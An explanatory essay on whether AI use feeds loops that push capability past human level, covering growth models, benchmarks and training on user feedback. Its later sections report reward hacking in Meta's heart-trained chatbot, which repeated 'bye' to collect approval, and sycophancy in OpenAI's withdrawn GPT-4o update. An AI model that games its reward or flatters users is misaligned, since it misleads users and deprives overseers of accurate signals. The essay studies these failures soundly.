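# Can growing use of AI drive its capabilities past human level? The feedback loops, the evidence and the consequences for misuse

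## What the claim says and what it assumes

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to write, answer questions, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer. The best known products built on them are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The models' abilities and their number of users have both grown quickly, and a common view holds that each trend drives the other. On this view, use of AI yields data, money and research labour, which developers turn into better models. Better models attract more use, and the cycle repeats until AI surpasses human intelligence. Meanwhile, people who want to do harm gain an increasingly powerful tool.

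Engineers call such a process a feedback loop, because its output becomes one of its own later inputs. Loops are ordinary. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, remark that most technologies arguably have them, so the mere presence of one in AI establishes very little. What matters is how much comes back on each pass and where the growth leads. The claim rests on six assumptions:

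1. Use yields something that improves models. The candidates are records of what people do with AI, the money they pay for it, and the research work that AI performs for its own developers.
2. That input raises capability appreciably. A company might collect a billion conversations and learn almost nothing from the second half of them.
3. People use more capable models more. They might not, if the old model already does what they need or the new one costs too much.
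4. The loops together are strong enough to make growth speed up. If too little comes back on each pass, they add to growth for a while and the effect fades.
5. Growth does not stop at human level, even though models learn largely from human writing and human judgement.
6. The gains reach people who misuse AI faster than they reach defenders. A model that finds flaws in software can help an intruder, and it can help the engineer who repairs the flaw.

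In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that evidence for one step of a catastrophe argument does not automatically support the rest of it. The warning applies here too, because the assumptions can fail separately. Capability could pass human level through steady growth, without accelerating, though it would take longer. Capability and use could also rise together without use causing the rise, if investors pay for computers long before customers do. And misuse, meaning harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, can get worse well before any system passes human level. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended, and that severe harm is possible through systems with little autonomy.

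The speed of AI progress still matters for misuse. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay on AI that helps to build its successors, argues that faster gains in capability would probably leave safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding further behind. Larger jumps between releases would also remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. This argument concerns safeguards in general and doesn't settle whether attackers gain more than defenders who have the same models.

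### How a model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, which in practice is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network text from the web, books and computer code, and it repeatedly predicts the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because in ordinary writing a question may be followed by another question as easily as by an answer.

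Later training turns the network into a product. Developers show it examples of good answers, then ask people to compare pairs of its own answers. They train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something and becomes more likely to repeat it if it scores well.

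A computer can score some tasks without a person, because a program passes or fails its tests and a sum is right or wrong. Training a model on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics. He is sceptical about runaway progress, and argues that gains on tasks a machine can mark do not imply gains on the other things an AI researcher does. Developers can also produce test problems and run the model on them without any customers, so some of the improvement that customers notice does not come from their use of the model.

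All of this needs computing power, or compute, supplied by specialised chips in large data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the final training runs for released models took about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experimental work took the other 90%. Developers need additional compute to run finished models for customers.

Once a developer deploys a model, its parameters normally stay fixed, so a user who corrects a mistake may see it again in a new conversation. Some products store notes about a user and show them to the model later, but this doesn't change the parameters. For the correction to improve the model, the developer has to record it, have permission to use it, distinguish it from bad corrections, and train the model again. Most of what users could teach the model can be lost at any of these steps, which the popular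 phrase "AI learns from its users" leaves out.

### Three loops and two kinds of use

In the data loop, use of AI produces data that trains better AI, which people then use more. For example, a programmer who accepts one suggested edit and rewrites another provides a little evidence about which suggestion was right.

In the revenue loop, use of AI brings in money that buys computing power for better AI, which people then use more. Cunningham and colleagues think it self-evident that this already happens at the level of individual firms, even if AI has yet to affect the economy as a whole.

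In the research loop, AI used inside a laboratory speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Models write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train new models.

The data and revenue loops depend on public use, while the research loop depends on use by a developer's own staff, so a laboratory could in principle benefit from the research loop without releasing its best model. People often state the claim in terms of public use but support it with evidence from inside laboratories. A typical example is Anthropic's statement, reported by Salvaggio, that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. This is evidence about how Anthropic's engineers work, not about whether customers make Claude more capable by talking to it.

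Public use does contribute to the research loop in one way, by bringing in money. In Cunningham and colleagues' fullest model, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for chips to run experiments, run AI systems that do research, and train the next AI model. Growing use could therefore speed up research even if nobody learned anything from customers' conversations.

### Where the idea comes from

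Part of the claim is familiar from web businesses. A search company uses people's clicks to improve how it ranks results for later users. Better rankings bring more searches, and a rival with fewer users has fewer clicks to learn from. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle in recommender systems, the programs that suggest videos, products and driving routes. Users' choices supply the training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices enter the next round of training.

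The review by Pedreschi and colleagues also shows that this kind of feedback loop can make a system worse. In one simulation of predictive policing that they discuss, a program sends officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers find more crime where there are more officers, and their reports go back into the program. Over time, the simulated pattern of crime drifts away from the historical record and accuracy falls. The review adds that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain on users' choices, which makes even the familiar commercial loop hard to measure.

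The other part of the claim is older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, was not pessimistic about this. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

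The argument gives only limited support to the claim about use. It starts from a machine that is already past human level, so it cannot explain how AI gets there. Its conclusion also does not follow from its premises alone. Cunningham and colleagues object that even a machine able to design better machines may not set off an intelligence explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the process stalls for lack of another input, such as chips for experiments.

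Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who popularised the term recursive self-improvement for AI that improves AI, made the idea more precise in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that throughout history, the thing doing the improving has stayed nearly constant. Natural selection shapes animals, which almost never change how selection works. Scientists build on earlier science, but with brains much like those of the people who invented farming. An AI able to rewrite its own workings would change this, because it could improve the thing doing the improving. Yudkowsky expected that below some threshold the AI could hardly improve itself and progress would stay flat, while above it progress would go "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, quotes him as expecting a local jump that takes weeks or hours.

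Hanson doubted the speed most of all. A doubling of ability within an hour would be far faster than any earlier growth, and he asked whether a single measure of "smarts" could sum up what different AIs can do. He preferred to reason from the economics of growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view as gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improve many technologies and each advance gives others something to build on. Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied that grouping self-improving AI with farming and industry nearly decides the question in advance.

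Hanson has since also argued that if better software makes it easier to write better software, it does so for everyone, and that a project that keeps its advances to itself gives up the revenue from selling them. Anyone who thinks customers drive progress has to agree with him here, because that theory requires widespread use, paying users and many rounds of release. Yet the outcome it predicts, AI that surpasses human abilities, comes from Good and Yudkowsky, and the spread of AI through the economy does not guarantee it.

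### How researchers measure capability

Two measures recur in this debate. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score. This lets researchers compare models that took different tests and keep tracking progress once a test is too easy to separate good models from better ones.

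The time horizon comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them, and finds the length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes a result of two hours and 42 minutes for an OpenAI model tested in November 2025, against a few minutes for GPT-4. Newer models have since passed that figure. These times refer to how long the tasks take a person. A model may finish a three-hour task in ten minutes, or take much longer than a person would. The magazine describes the measure as the time a model can keep going before it fails, which is a common misreading.

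Cunningham and colleagues use both measures but acknowledge that both are flawed. The most general problem, which Salvaggio raises about benchmarks, is that a test can only assess the kinds of problem that fit on a test. Choosing a research question or noticing that a project has become pointless is hard to mark automatically, so scores can climb while these abilities lag. The time horizon requires success only half the time, far below what most employers would accept, and it becomes unreliable as models complete nearly all of the longest tasks in the collection.

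The ECI has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain does not mean ten percent more intelligence. Whether progress appears to accelerate can therefore depend on the scale. The same progress can appear as a steady yearly rise in ECI score and as a time horizon that doubles every few months, so a straight line on one scale may be an upward curve on the other. Neither measure shows how much a model helps someone trying to do harm.

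### What "past human intelligence" could mean

The phrase covers three very different achievements, and the evidence for one is often put forward for another.

The weakest sense of passing human level is beating experts at a single task, which AI did long ago. Scientific American describes AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system from the company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times, without any record of human games. It beat earlier versions that had already defeated the world's best players, but its superiority was limited to Go.

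A system might instead surpass the best people at most intellectual work. Scientific American uses "superintelligence" in roughly this sense, for AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Good's definition is stricter because it covers every intellectual activity. This grade is hard to apply to today's models, which have learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime but can still fail at things a competent junior colleague would manage. A model's average across many abilities may exceed human level while some ability that a whole job depends on stays below it.

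The most demanding standard is to outperform all of humanity together. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) mean this when they write of systems whose abilities far exceed those of the human species as a whole. It would not be enough for a system to be smarter than any individual, because humanity also has billions of people who divide up the work, correct each other and preserve what they learn.

A large number of AI workers could make up for some of the difference. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that several recent models of self-improvement describe AI that comes to need less computing power, so that the same chips can run more AI workers, and suggests "labour explosion" as the more accurate name. A very large AI workforce might outproduce every human research institute even if none of its members were brilliant. Its size would depend on how many chips its owner could afford,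 and so in part on how many people were paying to use AI.

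## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

Whether a feedback loop fades or accelerates depends on how much further improvement each gain produces. Suppose a developer improves a model by 10 points on some scale, and each gain leads to another half as large. The first 10 points bring 5 more, those bring 2.5, and the total approaches 20. If each gain is instead nine tenths as large as the last, the total approaches 100. If each gain is larger than the last, the total grows without limit.

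The arithmetic covers only the effects of a single improvement. It leaves out researchers' continuing work, which would produce some progress even if the loop contributed nothing. A proper model has to include that work.

### Multiply along a loop, add across loops

Cunningham and colleagues base their analysis on a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. The central quantity in their analysis is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 the computing needed to train a model that predicts text as well as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

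The model describes each link between two quantities by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. Today's efficiency affects the rate of new discoveries in two ways. Past discoveries directly make the next ones easier or harder to find. They also make AI more capable, which helps researchers find further improvements.

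The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it. In an invented example, 1% more efficiency makes AI 1% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%, so the route through AI has a strength of 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The strengths of separate routes add up, so if the direct route has a strength of 0.5, the total is 0.8.

The threshold is one because the growth rate of efficiency is the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached. If the total is 0.8, a 1% higher level raises the yearly improvement by only 0.8%, so the growth rate falls slightly. If the total is 1.2, the yearly improvement rises by 1.2% and the growth rate increases. At exactly one, both rise by the same percentage, so growth stays exponential and every doubling takes the same time.

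The table shows what happens if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and the total elasticity never changes. Ten doublings improve efficiency roughly a thousandfold.

| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 23 years | 75 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

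Growth therefore slows below one, but it doesn't stop. At 0.5, efficiency still rises by more each year, but each doubling takes about 40% longer than the one before. At 0.8, a system still improves a thousandfold in 20 years. Cunningham and colleagues call this "fizzling out", a term that could wrongly suggest that growth halts.

Growth above one is called self-sustaining acceleration, which means that growth speeds up while everything supplied from outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers, stays constant. In practice, developers have kept adding people and chips, so progress can hold steady or speed up for years even if the loops would fade on their own.

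Even a weak feedback loop can speed up progress considerably. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) simulates a path on which AI without any feedback reaches broad competence after 24 years and a much higher level after 96. Adding a loop that stays below the threshold throughout shortens those times to about 21 and 74 years. Burtsev chose most of the values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The useful result is that the loop brings the higher level forward much more than the lower one, because its effects have longer to accumulate.

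### The condition with money and data

So far the developer has had a fixed stock of chips and data. In Cunningham and colleagues' fullest model, economic output pays for more of both. The algebra is the same whether output means a whole country's production or one AI company's revenue.

The full condition needs eight elasticities. The letters below are simpler than the paper's notation, and the values are invented.

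| Letter | One percent more of this... | ...changes this by a percentage of | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | algorithmic efficiency | AI capability | 1 |
| q | AI capability | the rate of algorithmic discovery | 0.3 |
| s | algorithmic efficiency | the rate of discovery, by the direct route | 0.5 |
| m | AI capability | output or revenue | 0.25 |
| t | training compute | AI capability | 1 |
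| d | data | AI capability | 0.5 |
| x | compute for experiments | the rate of discovery | 0.2 |
| k | compute for running AI researchers | the rate of discovery | 0.12 |

Growth accelerates by itself when

pq/(1 − s) + m(t + d) + pm(x + k)/(1 − s) > 1

The expression pq/(1 − s) describes the core research loop, in which better algorithms make better AI and better AI finds better algorithms. Subtracting s from both sides of the earlier test, s + pq > 1, and then dividing by 1 − s gives pq/(1 − s) > 1. The division accounts for discoveries making later ones easier or harder to find. Here the expression equals 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

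More capable AI brings in money, which buys chips for training and more data, and these raise capability again. This loop through training compute and data needs no algorithmic discoveries. Its value is m(t + d), which in the example is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375.

The remaining expression, pm(x + k)/(1 − s), represents the effect of spending revenue on research. Revenue buys chips to run both experiments and AI researchers, which speed up the discoveries that make AI more capable. With the invented values, the expression comes to 0.25 × 0.32/0.5 = 0.16.

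Each loop is well below one, but the total is 1.135, so growth accelerates. Showing that no single loop is strong enough would therefore not refute the claim. Halving the response of revenue to capability, from 0.25 to 0.125, cuts the total to about 0.87 and ends the acceleration, even though the research itself is unchanged. If extra data contributed nothing, the total would be 1.01, barely above the threshold.

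The condition relies on some strong simplifications. It assumes that 1% more output brings 1% more yearly investment in each kind of compute and in data, although a company might save the money or have investors who pay years in advance. It also combines everything a developer can train on into a single quantity called data, so a large value for d would not show that customers' conversations were worth much. The sum is the right test only when neither direct spillovers between discoveries nor the loop through training compute and data would accelerate growth alone. If either would, growth would accelerate whatever the sum was.

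Nobody has yet estimated the whole condition using empirical values. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the research loop is below its own threshold for now, though it is probably rising. They leave the calculation that includes economic loops to future work.

### What weakens a loop

The table of doublings uses constant elasticities, but elasticities are unlikely to stay constant for long. The most familiar reason is that researchers find the easy improvements first. Across industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct elasticity has been well below one, so steady progress has required ever more research effort.

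*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how automating research could make growth in AI efficiency accelerate. In Jones's model, twice as many researchers make less than twice as many discoveries because some duplicate each other's work, so the elasticity of discovery to the number of researchers, λ, is below 1. Past discoveries also make new ones harder to find, to a degree measured by β. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in efficiency slows. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. The total elasticity then becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6, for example, growth accelerates when β is 0.4 (a total of 1.2) but slows when β is 0.8 (a total of 0.8), so even full automation of research doesn't guarantee acceleration.

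A loop also weakens when progress requires something that AI does not supply. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it does, its productivity at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. If AI instantly did the work that takes up 80% of a project's time, and people took as long as before on the rest, the project would finish five times faster, but further improvements at the automated tasks would not speed it up any more.

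In AI research the scarce input might be human judgement, good data or chips for experiments. It might also be training compute, because many past algorithmic improvements worked best in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Under this formula, once efficiency exceeds compute, better algorithms don't raise capability until the developer has more training compute.

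They also give a reason to doubt that extreme. Researchers may have discovered methods suited to huge training runs because they expected ever larger runs. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that work with that supply, as university groups with small budgets already do to some extent. Past dependence on growing compute is evidence of a bottleneck, but nobody needed to work around a fixed supply while compute was growing.

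Some improvements have a limit. If a piece of code runs at half the speed its chip allows, no engineer or AI can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

If AI helps with some parts of AI development more than others, progress is likely to come in spurts. For example, a training process might have two necessary steps that each use 50 units of compute, only one of which AI can improve. Cutting that step's compute tenfold would reduce the total from 100 units to 55, but a second tenfold cut would reduce it only to 50.5. Someone who measured the loop during the first improvement could correctly find that progress was accelerating, yet badly overestimate how much would follow in the next few years. Progress would speed up again if AI began to help with the other step.

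In Burtsev's simulations, a spurt has lasting effects. Each scenario starts with half of AI's potential help to research lost to the work of checking, integrating and deploying it. That loss shrinks as AI improves, while the remaining problems get harder. In one scenario, the loop rises slightly above the threshold and falls back below it before AI reaches the lower of the two capability levels. AI still reaches that level after about 13 years instead of 24, and takes another 12 years to reach the higher level instead of 72. A scientific breakthrough that opened up new problems could start another spurt.

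### Narrow and broad acceleration

The discussion so far has treated capability as one quantity, but the skills that speed up AI research are only some of the skills people want from AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability has to feed back for the research loop to accelerate.

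Broad capability can lag if algorithmic gains carry over to it less and less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the research loop has a total elasticity of 1.1, enough for algorithms to improve at an accelerating rate. If each 1% gain in efficiency also shrinks the carry-over to broad capability by 0.2%, the figure for broad capability is 0.9. AI's progress at making AI efficient would speed up, while its progress at most other work would slow down.

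The authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably extend beyond algorithms to other tasks where a computer can check the answer, including much of mathematics and programming, while AI would improve slowly at messier work. By the standards set out earlier, the resulting system might surpass every human expert in several fields without surpassing people at most intellectual work.

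Narrow progress could also be harder to fund. In this model, output depends on broad capability, so a laboratory might make very large gains in optimising its own software without attracting many new customers, leaving the revenue loop no stronger. But a narrow system might find a way for AI systems to learn new skills from far fewer examples, which could carry over to almost every task. Neither possibility follows from the model, because the extent to which narrow progress carries over has to be measured.

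### Linked laboratories and industries

Improvements also move between organisations, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. If two laboratories each get back only 70% of their own gains on the next round, both loops fade. But if each also picks up 40% of the other's gains, and both start with the same gain, each receives 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times that gain on the next round, and both loops accelerate.

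Burtsev derives the general version of this result for any number of laboratories. It suggests another way that wide use of AI can affect progress, since a better programming tool sold to outsiders can help research that its developer doesn't know about. It also means that measurements inside one company could miss an acceleration of the whole field.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole sectors of research. In its model, discoveries and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. For instance, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Higher economic output also pays for more research in every sector.

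They prove that growth in the model becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, when the technological and economic loops together overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The test uses the whole table of links between sectors. After a gain has gone round the network many times, it settles into a fixed mix across the sectors, and each further round multiplies it by the same factor, called the dominant eigenvalue. Growth accelerates when this factor exceeds one. A sector whose feedback is too weak to accelerate growth on its own can therefore still help push the factor for the whole network above one.

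The proof shows what follows from the model's assumptions, but the timing depends on a simulation. When Davidson and colleagues set a simple version of the model to match trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity (a date at which the equations give an infinite result) within six years. They report that the finding holds despite bottlenecks if automation of further tasks advances fast enough. That is a substantial condition, because so much depends on the tasks AI cannot yet do.

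Hardly anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recommends reading the date when a model reaches infinity as a time before which something missing from the model must take over. The model's curve can still describe real progress well for a while, possibly across an enormous range of capability, before progress hits a limit. So the six years are better read as a sign of how strong the modelled loops are than as a prediction of what will happen in the sixth year.

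### How long each round takes

Two feedback loops of equal strength can behave very differently if one takes a week to complete a cycle and the other takes five years. A developer can change the software around a deployed model in days or weeks, but training a new model usually takes months, and building a large data centre takes years. Customer revenue may therefore strengthen a loop considerably but do little for the next model.

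Burtsev calculates how the delay in each round of a feedback loop limits its speed. If each round multiplies an extra gain by 1.5, a delay of half a year, which he assumes in his main scenarios, lets the gain grow at most about 2.25-fold in a year. A delay of three years limits growth to about 14% a year. Adding researchers or chips can bring a laboratory closer to the maximum, but only a shorter delay or a larger multiplier raises it.

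Delay also determines whether capability can become infinite, as it does in simpler models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if every round takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large the gain per round. It can still grow faster than any exponential. To reach infinity by a particular date, the rounds have to get shorter quickly enough. In an old example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they help to improve, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. No factory could deliver new generations of chips at that pace, so real progress would fall behind this schedule early on.

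The software loop may be the fastest, but also the least certain to accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, and they apply only after AI has taken over AI research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, similarly conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would have dramatic economic effects. But 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops beyond algorithmic research may take five to 20 years to transform society, while the software loop might take a few months.

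The delay makes it hard to tell from the outside whether AI is above or below the threshold. Burtsev points out that a loop that has just crossed it can look like ordinary progress for several cycles, while a loop below it can look explosive if a developer is adding a lot of money and staff. In the table of doublings, totals of 0.8 and 1.2 differ by only about three months at the second doubling. A steep line on a benchmark chart could appear in either case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to measure how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next one, and whether that contribution is growing faster than the remaining problems are getting harder.

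## How models are trained on what users do

The data loop works only if a developer uses what people do with one model to train the next. Several companies have described how they do this with live products, and some give figures. The gains are mostly modest, and some are in how much people like the model rather than in what it can do.

### From a conversation to a training signal

The process starts with logging. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at the chip company NVIDIA that answers staff questions about matters such as benefits, company policy and the cafeteria menu. For each answer, the system stores the question, the documents it retrieved, the component that handled the question and the time each stage took. It also stores any thumbs-up or thumbs-down, along with any reason the employee gives. The extra detail helps engineers work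 out which component failed, which a thumbs-down alone doesn't show.

The developer then has to decide which data it may keep. NVIDIA was studying its own employees' use of its own tool, but it still had to strip personal information from the logs to comply with European and Californian privacy law. Its own policies also restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, which limited the analysis. A developer that sells a model to other businesses also needs their permission to train on their work. A customer who refuses still brings in revenue but contributes nothing to the data loop, so use can grow much faster than the data the developer is free to train on.

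The developer then turns behaviour into a signal that can steer training. The common signals differ in how close they come to measuring success.

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | Approval | People reward warmth and agreement, and miss errors they can't spot |
| Thumbs-down | Disapproval | People may dislike a correct answer or a justified refusal |
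| Rephrased question | Probable dissatisfaction, sometimes with a hint about the fault | The person may have changed their mind |
| Accepted suggestion | Approval at first sight | The person may delete it a minute later |
| Edit that stays in the code | Something closer to success | Bad code survives if nobody looks at it |
| Passed test or finished task | Success, as the check defines it | The check may leave out what the person cared about |
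| Return the following week | Overall satisfaction, or habit | The person may have no good alternative |

Even the simplest signal involves guesswork. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified programming tool that reports a suggestion as accepted when the user presses the Tab key. It reports a rejection if the user makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The training data can therefore include a rejection from a programmer who only looked away to answer the phone.

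Developers can train on such signals in two main ways. They can use each reaction directly as a reward for the answer that provoked it, which requires a lot of user traffic. Or they can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict reactions to new answers. A reward model makes better use of scarce ratings, but using its predictions as rewards will also reinforce answers that it mistakenly rates highly.

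Before release, the developer runs the new model on a fixed set of tests. It then does an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version. If the results look good, everyone gets the new model, and a careful developer keeps the old one ready in case it has to switch back.

Usage data has a clear advantage over the judgements of hired annotators, because users' reactions accumulate as people use a model, without the larger labelling budget that more annotation would require.

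### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs one of the fastest publicly described data loops. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and may suggest it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

Bad suggestions interrupt people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

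0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted gets an average reward of 0.15, so training makes the model more likely to show it. One with a 10% chance gets an average of −0.15, so training makes the model more likely to show nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor applies the reward with a method called policy gradient. After each suggestion, the algorithm calculates which small changes to the parameters would have made that suggestion more likely. It makes those changes if the reward was positive and the opposite ones if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the reward. In symbols, the update follows the average of R(s, a)∇log π(a | s), where s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward.

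The average gives the right direction only if the suggestions came from the same model that is being trained. After an update, the old logs come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. In 2025 this took one and a half to two hours. This favours a company with heavy traffic today over one with a large archive of past data.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that people would have rejected. That helps programmers, but it's weak evidence that the model could solve harder programming problems. Jain also describes a simpler remedy, apparently used in an early version of the rival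 tool GitHub Copilot, in which a small separate program estimated how promising each suggestion was and hid the weak ones. That would reduce interruptions without changing the main model.

### Learning from hearts

A chatbot's users rarely give such a clear verdict. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training rewards users' approval alongside helpfulness and safety. They worked on Meta's AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a response to leave a heart. Only about one message in 1,000 receives one. The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, although this correlation doesn't show that the answers they hearted brought them back.

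The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, including about 100,000 with hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score closely tracked the change in hearts that users gave, with a correlation of 0.95.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. The rewards for helpfulness and safety came from annotators' judgements and were the same in all three. Predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one, against 0.7 for helpfulness. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

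Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. Because hearts are rare, the larger gain amounts to roughly 280 extra hearts per million messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. The test assigned each user to one version, and one person's reactions tend to be similar.

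Meanwhile, the helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The main visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The share of responses containing "bye" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the aggressive version. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing the word had been twice as likely as others to get one. In some conversations, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn to a person who had typed only gibberish. AI researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that training raises the score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure.

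Han and colleagues also report that their reward model penalised some justified refusals and was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. This is the most damaging result in the paper for the claim that use drives capability. A better reward model might learn to detect errors that users notice, but hearts contain no information about the ones they miss.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

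OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of this training. The company had by then released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Each involved reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The weights on those signals shape how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, users' stored memories and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the increase in sycophancy.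 In some cases, memory made the sycophancy worse.

The update then did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it. User approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release, and an A/B test that measures approval is poorly suited to detecting a model that has learned to please users too much.

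OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night, engineers tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This history doesn't prove that the ratings caused the failure, because several things changed together and OpenAI published no experiment that separates their effects. The company still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta's test is better evidence about cause because it varied a single weight.

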